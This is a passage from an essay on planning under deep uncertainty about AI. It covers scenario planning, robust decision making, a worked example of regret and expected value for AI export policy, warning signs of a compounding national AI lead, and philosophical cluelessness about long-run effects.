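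Trammell and Patel reply to a related worry, that people whose work is worthless will lose their political power. They suggest that people might keep some power because they could still do great damage, for instance with biological weapons. The commenter answered that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a government run by machines. A government might also respond to the danger by controlling its citizens more tightly. The commenter has the stronger argument, and if citizens lose their power, redistribution becomes less likely.

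The capital argument supports a prediction only if property rights survive and governments don't redistribute much. Under those conditions, it implies that patient savers who start rich will win. To name them, a forecaster would have to know who owned the most valuable capital when machines replaced workers, and who would go on saving.

### Which bowl?

The ball is easy to predict because there is only one bowl. Suppose instead that it starts near the top of a ridge between two bowls, and that its position *x* changes according to

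d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³.

Suppose a ball starts near the top of a ridge between two bowls. The top of the ridge is at 0, and the bottoms of the bowls are at −1 and 1. The ball rolls to 1 if it starts even slightly to the right of the top, and to −1 if it starts slightly to the left. If a forecaster measures the starting position as 0.01, with a typical error of 0.02, the ball is almost certain to end up at the bottom of a bowl, but the chance that it will be the right-hand bowl is only about 69%. A small push can change which bowl the ball ends up in, but only near the start.

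The far future seems to have several possible stable outcomes. Hanson's frontier requires that nobody stops the competition, but someone probably has to stop it for a permanent regime to form. Ana's descendants can stay rich only if some institution protects their property for centuries. What people do during the years that are hardest to predict may determine which of these happens. Hanson thinks the crucial time to coordinate settlers begins when competitive interstellar travel first becomes possible, because nobody at home can control groups that have gone far enough.

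A forecast can also be accurate and still leave out nearly everything people care about. *The future of humanity* describes a scenario in which a sphere of technology spreads out from the Earth at a large fraction of the speed of light. Its growth might be very simple to predict from outside, but what kind of lives it contained, if any, would depend on how it began and what happened inside.

Most of these end states are also too far away to help predict who will hold power a few years after superhuman AI becomes widely available. Hanson's frontier is up to a million years away, and Ana needs a century to become six times as rich as Ben, though higher returns would speed this up. Only lock-in could plausibly begin within those few years, but it is also the end state that helps least in predicting the winner, because almost any sufficiently powerful group could, in principle, make its rule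 permanent.

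## How can one plan for a period one cannot model?

A government whose companies lead in AI has to decide whether they may sell it abroad before anyone knows whether the lead will last. It can't wait for a reliable forecast, because the companies keep selling in the meantime. Water engineers have a similar problem when they build a reservoir that has to supply a town in 2070, because nobody knows how much rain will fall then or how many people will live there. Engineers and policy analysts have therefore worked out ways to choose a plan without first agreeing on a forecast.

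*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this kind of problem deep uncertainty. It arises when decision makers don't know, or can't agree on, which model links their actions to the results or how likely future events are. A lottery player doesn't face it, because they can calculate the exact odds.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe a scale of increasingly deep uncertainty. It starts with certainty, followed by known odds, as in a lottery. Further down, people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities, and at the bottom they can't list the outcomes. Uncertainty may also lie in different parts of a model. For example, better measurements could reduce uncertainty about the feedback strengths in RAND's model of an AI lead, but would not make up for the model leaving out trade.

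Planners usually make the best forecast they can and then choose the best plan for it. Lempert and colleagues think this tends to go wrong under deep uncertainty in one of two ways. Either people argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or they agree on a forecast and choose a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong. Economists who expect growth of 3% and forecasters who expect 85% could argue for years without asking whether any policy would work in both cases.

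### Planning with several stories

In scenario planning, a group picks the uncertainties that matter most to it, writes a few contrasting stories about the future, and asks how each plan would turn out in each story. A common technique combines the extremes of two uncertainties, which gives four stories. For AI, the two uncertainties might be whether a lead fades or compounds, and whether companies sell their best models or keep them.

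Government agencies in the United States and France began using scenarios in the 1950s. Companies took them up after Shell, an oil company that already used them, responded well to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that by 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used scenarios. Shell's success is weak evidence that scenarios work, since people would hardly have repeated the story if Shell had done badly. When Phadnis and colleagues looked for experiments on whether scenarios change managers' judgment, they found only three, all on students. Two measured the students' confidence, with opposite results.

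Phadnis and colleagues then ran workshops in which transport executives and planners judged real American investments, such as roads, railways and ports, over the next 30 years. Each expert read one scenario and discussed it in the morning with others who had read it. In the afternoon, the groups compared conclusions. In two workshops, 55% and 69% of the judgments changed, but the experts were about as confident at the end as at the beginning. In one of these workshops, the share of judgments in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73%. Experts also came to prefer more flexible versions of some investments.

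The study had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. It also doesn't show that the new judgments were better, and nobody will know whether they were until the 30 years have passed.

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) compared scenarios with forecasts more directly in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked people to recommend a way of managing a fishery, giving some of them scenarios and others forecasts. Those given scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that worked across the full range of conditions, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Whether their choices were better depends on how much attention the worst cases deserve.

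Other findings are less encouraging. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, studied four companies and found that people relied more on intuition after scenario planning, which could be good or bad. *Looking back on looking forward*, a review for the European Environment Agency, warns that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they contain irrelevant information or lack support from the right people. Overall, there is fair evidence that scenarios change what people choose, but very little that they improve results.

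### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

A workshop can discuss three or four stories. Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, uses a computer to test a plan in hundreds or thousands. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, propose that planners stop asking what the long-term future will bring and ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests. The method has four steps:

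1. The people involved agree on their goals, the plans they could adopt and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a model many times, changing the uncertain assumptions each time, and record how each plan does.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions in which a plan fails.
4. Everyone compares the plans, tries to repair the weak ones and, if necessary, starts again.

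A water agency in southern California used the method to check a plan it had made in 2005 without considering climate change. The analysts ran 200 cases up to 2030. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency had expected. Costs rose that much only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. So the agency could decide what it would do in that situation without having to agree on a climate forecast.

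RAND's work on terrorism insurance is closer to the problem with AI, because the result depended on a political decision. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress promised to pay part of the losses from very large attacks. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew that promise. The cost to taxpayers depended on how much a future Congress would give uninsured owners. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed it would give them nothing and concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money.

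RAND's analysts tried every level of compensation from nothing to 100%, and also varied 16 other quantities. At almost any level above zero, the conclusion reversed and renewal saved money. Congress renewed the promise. The analysts gave useful advice without predicting the political decision about compensation. That decision was easy to model, though, because compensation can only range from nothing to 100%. Governments might respond to superhuman AI in ways that nobody has thought to model.

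The evidence for robust decision making consists mostly of cases like these, and it comes from the people who developed the method. These cases show that the method can change an agency's plan or a debate in Congress, but not how the same officials would have done with an ordinary forecast and some common sense.

### A choice about exports

An example with invented payoffs shows how someone can choose sensibly without a precise forecast. A government wants its country to be rich and safe, and has to decide how freely its companies may export AI. If the country's lead in AI is going to fade anyway, restrictions lose sales for little benefit. If the lead would compound, open access gives away something very valuable.

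| Policy | Payoff if the lead fades | Payoff if the lead compounds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict exports | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Open access | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Staged access with monitoring | 6 | 6 | 3 |

A policy's regret is how many points it scores below the best policy for the same circumstances. If the lead fades, the best policy is open access, which scores 8, so restricting exports, which scores 2, has a regret of 6. Staged access is never the best policy in hindsight, but its regret is at most 3.

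A government willing to use probabilities can compare expected values. Let *p* be the chance that the lead compounds. Restricting exports is worth 2 + 7*p*, open access is worth 8 − 7*p*, and staged access is worth 6. Staged access has the highest expected value when *p* is between 2/7 and 4/7, or about 29% and 57%. Two advisers who put the chance at 30% and 55% should therefore both recommend staged access.

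Mogensen and Thorstad describe how RAND did the same with real policies, comparing a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, and both together. The analysts tested the policies on a sample of 1,611 combinations of assumptions, then worked out which probabilities would favour each policy. The combination beat the tax alone if there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and at least a moderate chance that the economy broke the standard assumptions about learning and economies of scale.

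Other payoffs would change the choice about exports. Suppose staged access had a payoff of only 4 in either case. Its largest regret would be 5, still the smallest of the three, but for every *p*, either restriction or open access would have a higher expected value. Even at *p* = 3/7, where those two do equally well, each has an expected value of 5. A government that only wanted to minimize its largest regret would still choose staged access, which seems a mistake.

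Adding an option can also change which of the existing policies has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the new option is a total ban on exports with huge subsidies for domestic industry, with a payoff of 0 if the lead fades and 14 if it compounds. With the original payoffs, the largest regrets become 6 for restricting exports, 13 for open access, and 8 for both staged access and the new plan. Restricting exports now has the smallest, although the payoffs of the first three policies haven't changed. Regret is useful for finding where a policy is vulnerable, but this sensitivity to the list of options makes it a poor rule to follow without further judgment.

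The payoffs also depend on whose interests count. A country that buys its AI from the leader would probably score open access much higher than 1 if the lead compounds.

### Plans that change

Staged access is worth about 6 in the example only if the monitoring works. Suppose the government starts with a few trusted buyers, waits for evidence, and then either opens access fully or restricts it. If waiting costs one point and the evidence points the right way with probability *q*, the policy pays

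8*q* + 2(1 − *q*) − 1 = 1 + 6*q* if the lead fades, and

9*q* + 1(1 − *q*) − 1 = 8*q* if it compounds.

If the evidence is right 80% of the time, staged access is worth 5.8 or 6.4, depending on the case, which is close to the figures in the table. If the evidence is right only half the time, staged access is worth 4 in both cases, and the government would do better to choose one of the other policies immediately. Unless the evidence is right at least about 65% of the time, there is no *p* at which staged access has the highest expected value.

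Planners call this an adaptive plan. It sets out what to do now, what to watch, and what to do if the measurements reach certain levels. The water agency considered checking every five years whether demand was outrunning supply, and acting if the gap passed a fixed limit. In the model, adding these checks to the 2005 plan cut high-cost cases from about 120 to about 30. The agency adopted them along with more recycling and storage for dry years, which brought the number down to 25. These are large improvements, but they come from simulations in which supply and demand were easy to measure and waiting five years did little harm. With AI, five years could be far too long to wait.

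A government can change course only if it has kept other options open. A road builder who buys enough land for four lanes can build two and add the others if traffic grows, though the extra land is wasted if it doesn't. An export licence that lasts one year leaves a government more choice than one that lasts ten. Letting foreigners rent a model leaves more choice than publishing it, since nobody can recall a published model. Restrictions aren't fully reversible either, because customers who turn to a Chinese supplier may never come back. The transport experts preferred flexible investments after using scenarios, but that shows only that people want flexibility, not that it is worth the price.

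### What would lasting dominance look like early on?

A large lead is not a warning sign by itself, because rivals may still be catching up. Better signs would be that the gap is growing, that the leader is using its gains to make further gains, and that copying no longer helps rivals catch up. The thresholds in the table are matters of judgment.

| What to watch | Warning sign | How it could mislead |
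|---|---|---|
| What the best models can do | Rivals fall further behind in ability at several measurements in a row | Tests become too easy, and companies hide their best models |
| Who pays for chips | Income from AI pays for most of the leader's new data centres | A temporary shortage can raise profits |
| Copying | Rivals fall further behind even when they can buy and study the leader's products | A new defence against copying may work for only a year |
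| Sales | The leader's companies use their best models to gain ground in other industries and stop selling them | They may be holding the models back for safety |
| National growth | The leader grows five points a year faster than everyone else for several years | A building boom can have the same effect for a while |

Growth is the most direct sign, but it may be the last to appear. If a country with a quarter of world output kept growing five points faster than the rest, it would take about 23 years to reach half, leaving plenty of time to respond. If AI were rapidly improving itself, there might be almost no time to respond. In RAND's model of such cases, even strong restrictions rarely prevented a hundredfold gap once the leader was five times as rich as its rival.

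A sign is useful only if it is much more likely to appear when the lead is compounding than when it isn't. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that the lead will compound. If a sign appears in 80% of the cases where leads compound and 20% of those where they fade, seeing it should raise the estimate to 73%, and not seeing it should lower the estimate to 14%. Rapid revenue growth at the leading companies might appear in 95% of the cases where leads compound and 90% of those where they fade, so seeing it would raise the estimate only to 41%.

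### Forecasts that help with a decision

If forecasters give China a 20% chance of leading in AI by 2035, an American official still doesn't know whether export controls would raise or lower that chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives this as one reason governments make little use of forecasts, and recommends conditional questions instead. An official could ask how much computing power Chinese companies will have in 2030 if controls stay in place, and how much if Congress lifts them.

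As with elections held during a recession, the policy may not have caused the difference between the two answers, because a government is more likely to tighten controls when a rival is catching up. Astral Codex Ten describes one remedy, which is to ask for a separate forecast for each combination of relevant facts, such as how large the lead was beforehand and whether the two countries were close to war. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people, but an AI could forecast them all at a modest cost. At least one company is trying something similar, but there are no studies yet of how well it works.

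Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that it doesn't work to tell an AI forecaster to assume very fast progress and then ask it about policy. They said the AI just gives higher numbers for everything to do with AI, without working out what would follow.

#### What RAND's review recommends

The main advice in Sarma and colleagues' review is to use AGI forecasts as military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the war is possible and its consequences would be severe. Sarma and colleagues had language models write most of the review, then checked and revised it themselves, which included removing references to papers that didn't exist.

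They also recommend deciding in advance what would make a government reconsider its plans. Their examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Different policies need different evidence. A government should base security measures on what AI can do, even before anyone sells it. It can wait for actual job losses before helping workers, but only if it has already built a system to deliver the help, which takes years.

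The review also warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy barely changed. Sarma and colleagues think it is hard to set the right thresholds in advance, and that people will disagree about what a threshold means when AI reaches it. They would rather use indicators to guide regular reviews. Regular reviews are reasonable, but a government can hold them and still do nothing. Export licences that expire unless officials renew them would be a useful compromise, because they would force a decision without settling in advance what it should be.

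The review finds many weaknesses in the forecasts themselves. No forecast of AGI has reached its target date, so forecasters have no track record on AGI to judge. In a set of 95 old predictions about AI, experts' forecasts looked no different from other people's. Forecasts can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median for the full automation of work was 2116.

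Tests of AI also become outdated quickly. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI was still well below expert level, and by September AI could solve almost all of it. Most of the influential models of AI progress come from one person or a small team, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results. The review calls for outside checking of these models, a wider range of methods, and better records inside AI companies of how much research AI is doing.

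A forecast can also help make itself true. Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became a target for the industry. A forecast that one country is about to dominate AI could similarly lead investors to believe that the race is over.

Sarma and colleagues rate figures on computing power and investment as the most reliable signals, and forecasts of economic effects as among the least reliable. They chose not to compare countries, so their review is little help in predicting which will lead. They admit that if AGI arrives within a few years, most of the preparations they recommend will come too late.

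### Could we be clueless about the far future?

So far, a policy has counted as good if it works well over a few decades. But its effects will continue for much longer, and some philosophers worry that we have no idea whether those later effects will be good or bad. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people, who delay others in turn, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds is enough to change which child they have. What those children and their descendants do will matter far more than one safe crossing, and nobody can know whether it will be better or worse than what would have happened otherwise.

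These unknown effects do not literally cancel out, although some reply that they do. Suppose an action has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average effect will be close to zero, but the total will typically be about 80 points above or below zero. With a million effects, the total will typically be about 800 points above or below zero, so a known benefit of one point would be tiny in comparison.

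A better version of the reply uses expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and there is no reason to think either action is more likely to do so. The unknown effects may be huge, but they give no reason to prefer either action. The philosopher James Lenman objected that this assumes even odds, which depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Greaves replies that people need some reasoning of this kind even to interpret medical trials. She concludes that a limited version must be right, although nobody has yet stated it exactly.

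Greaves thinks the reply fails when there are real reasons to expect large effects in both directions. Giving out bed nets saves children from malaria, but it also affects the size of the population, perhaps for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments depend on quite different facts, so there is no reason they should be equally strong. She says the same about large government decisions, such as whether to go to war.

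Export controls on AI are another case. They might keep dangerous systems away from reckless governments for long enough to make those systems safe. They might also push rivals to build a chip industry that nobody else can influence, or make them desperate enough to start a war. The arguments for and against are unlikely to balance exactly.

Greaves considers describing such a situation with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the export example, someone whose range for *p* is 30% to 55% can choose easily, because staged access has the highest expected value throughout. If the range is 20% to 70%, open access is best at one end and restriction at the other. One rule Greaves discusses would then permit all three policies, and another would permit none. She thinks the most promising view is that there is no definite answer, which may describe the problem well but doesn't help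 anyone who has to choose.

Greaves isn't sure how serious this is. Choosing a career or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these choices without feeling paralysed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between easy and hard cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

Cluelessness is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know how an export policy will affect the year 3000. It is a much weaker objection to planning for the 2030s, because a government can at least name the main effects over that period and watch for them. If AI made some regime permanent, whoever took power in the 2030s might still hold it centuries later. We would then be less clueless about the far future, but mistakes in the 2030s would matter much more.

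### Can these methods mislead the people who use them?

The transport workshops support the common complaint that scenarios anchor their readers. Experts who had spent the morning on a scenario in which an investment was useful came to favour it more, and those whose scenario showed it failing came to favour it less, although nobody had told them their scenario was likely. An official who has read only one vivid story about AI will probably be swayed in the same way. A ministry could reduce this effect by giving officials different stories and asking for their opinions before and after they compare notes, much as the workshops did.

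Detailed stories can also seem more likely than they are. Sarma and colleagues report the sceptics' point that a story can be implausible even when each step in it is plausible.

Robust decision making has a similar weakness, because it may bring back the probabilities it was supposed to avoid. The share of cases in which a plan fails depends on which cases the analysts chose, like the shares in RAND's simulations of an AI lead, yet it is natural to read 120 failures in 200 cases as a 60% chance of failure. Mogensen and Thorstad take this objection seriously but think it may have an answer. The safest use of the method is to find which conditions make a plan fail, as the water agency did, and to pay less attention to how many cases fail.

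Planners who use the method often look for a plan that is good enough in most futures, rather than the best in any. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. In the export example, if any payoff of at least 5 is good enough, staged access is acceptable in both cases and each of the other policies in only one. If the standard is 7, staged access is acceptable in neither. Someone has to set the standard, and an official with a favourite policy can choose one that suits it.

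Officials can also use robustness as an excuse for doing very little. The investments that Sarma and colleagues call robust include technical expertise, better tests and international meetings. These would be useful in almost any future, and are easy to agree on because they don't settle hard questions, such as who may buy the best AI. The opposite mistake is also possible. As Sarma and colleagues point out, people could justify almost any amount of spending on precautions by citing a small chance of catastrophe.

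A simple safeguard is to put the present policy in the table with the others. If the government in the example already allows open access, doing nothing has the largest regret of the three policies. Officials who say they are keeping their options open should be able to say what evidence would make them act and when they expect to have it. If they can't, they have in practice chosen to keep the present policy.
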